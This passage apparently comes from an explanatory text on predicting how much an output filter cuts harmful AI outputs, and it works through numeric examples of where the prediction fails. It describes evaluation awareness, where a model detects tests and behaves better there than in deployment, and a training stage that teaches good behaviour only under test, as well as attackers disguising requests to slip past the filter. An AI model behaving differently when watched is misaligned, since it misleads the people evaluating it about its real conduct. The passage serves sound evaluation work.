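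The formula is correct only if the test includes every type of task found in deployment and the filter's effect on each type is the same in both settings. Evaluation awareness can break the second condition. Suppose the model detects the test and produces fewer harmful outputs there than in deployment. In deployment without the filter, it produces harmful outputs for 45% of simple requests and 60% of agent tasks. If the filter still stops two thirds of the harmful outputs on simple requests and one in twenty on agent tasks, it lowers these rates by 30 and 3 percentage points. The overall reduction is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 3 = 11.1 points, more than the predicted 7.4. Yet 44.4% of outputs are still harmful with the filter on, compared with the predicted 29.6%.

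Tests can also overstate a training stage's effect. If the stage taught the model to behave well only when it recognises a test, the stage would have a large effect in every test and none in ordinary use. Reweighting the results by type of task would not reveal this, because the measured effect would be too large for every type.

Attackers may also adapt to the filter. If they learn to disguise simple requests, the filter's effect on those might fall from 20 points to 5, and its overall effect would then be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 points. They may instead switch to tasks on which the filter has little effect. Suppose agent tasks make up 70% of requests without the filter but 90% with it. The rate of harmful outputs would be 37% without the filter and 35.2% with it (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 38%), a reduction of only 1.8 points. The formula can't give this result because it assumes the same mix of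 tasks with and without the filter.

A developer can check part of the prediction after release by keeping a sample of the drafts that the filter blocks and counting how many are harmful for each type of task. This measures what the filter stops in real use without exposing users to the blocked text. It does not measure what people would have asked for without the filter, which would require a comparison group that has no filter.
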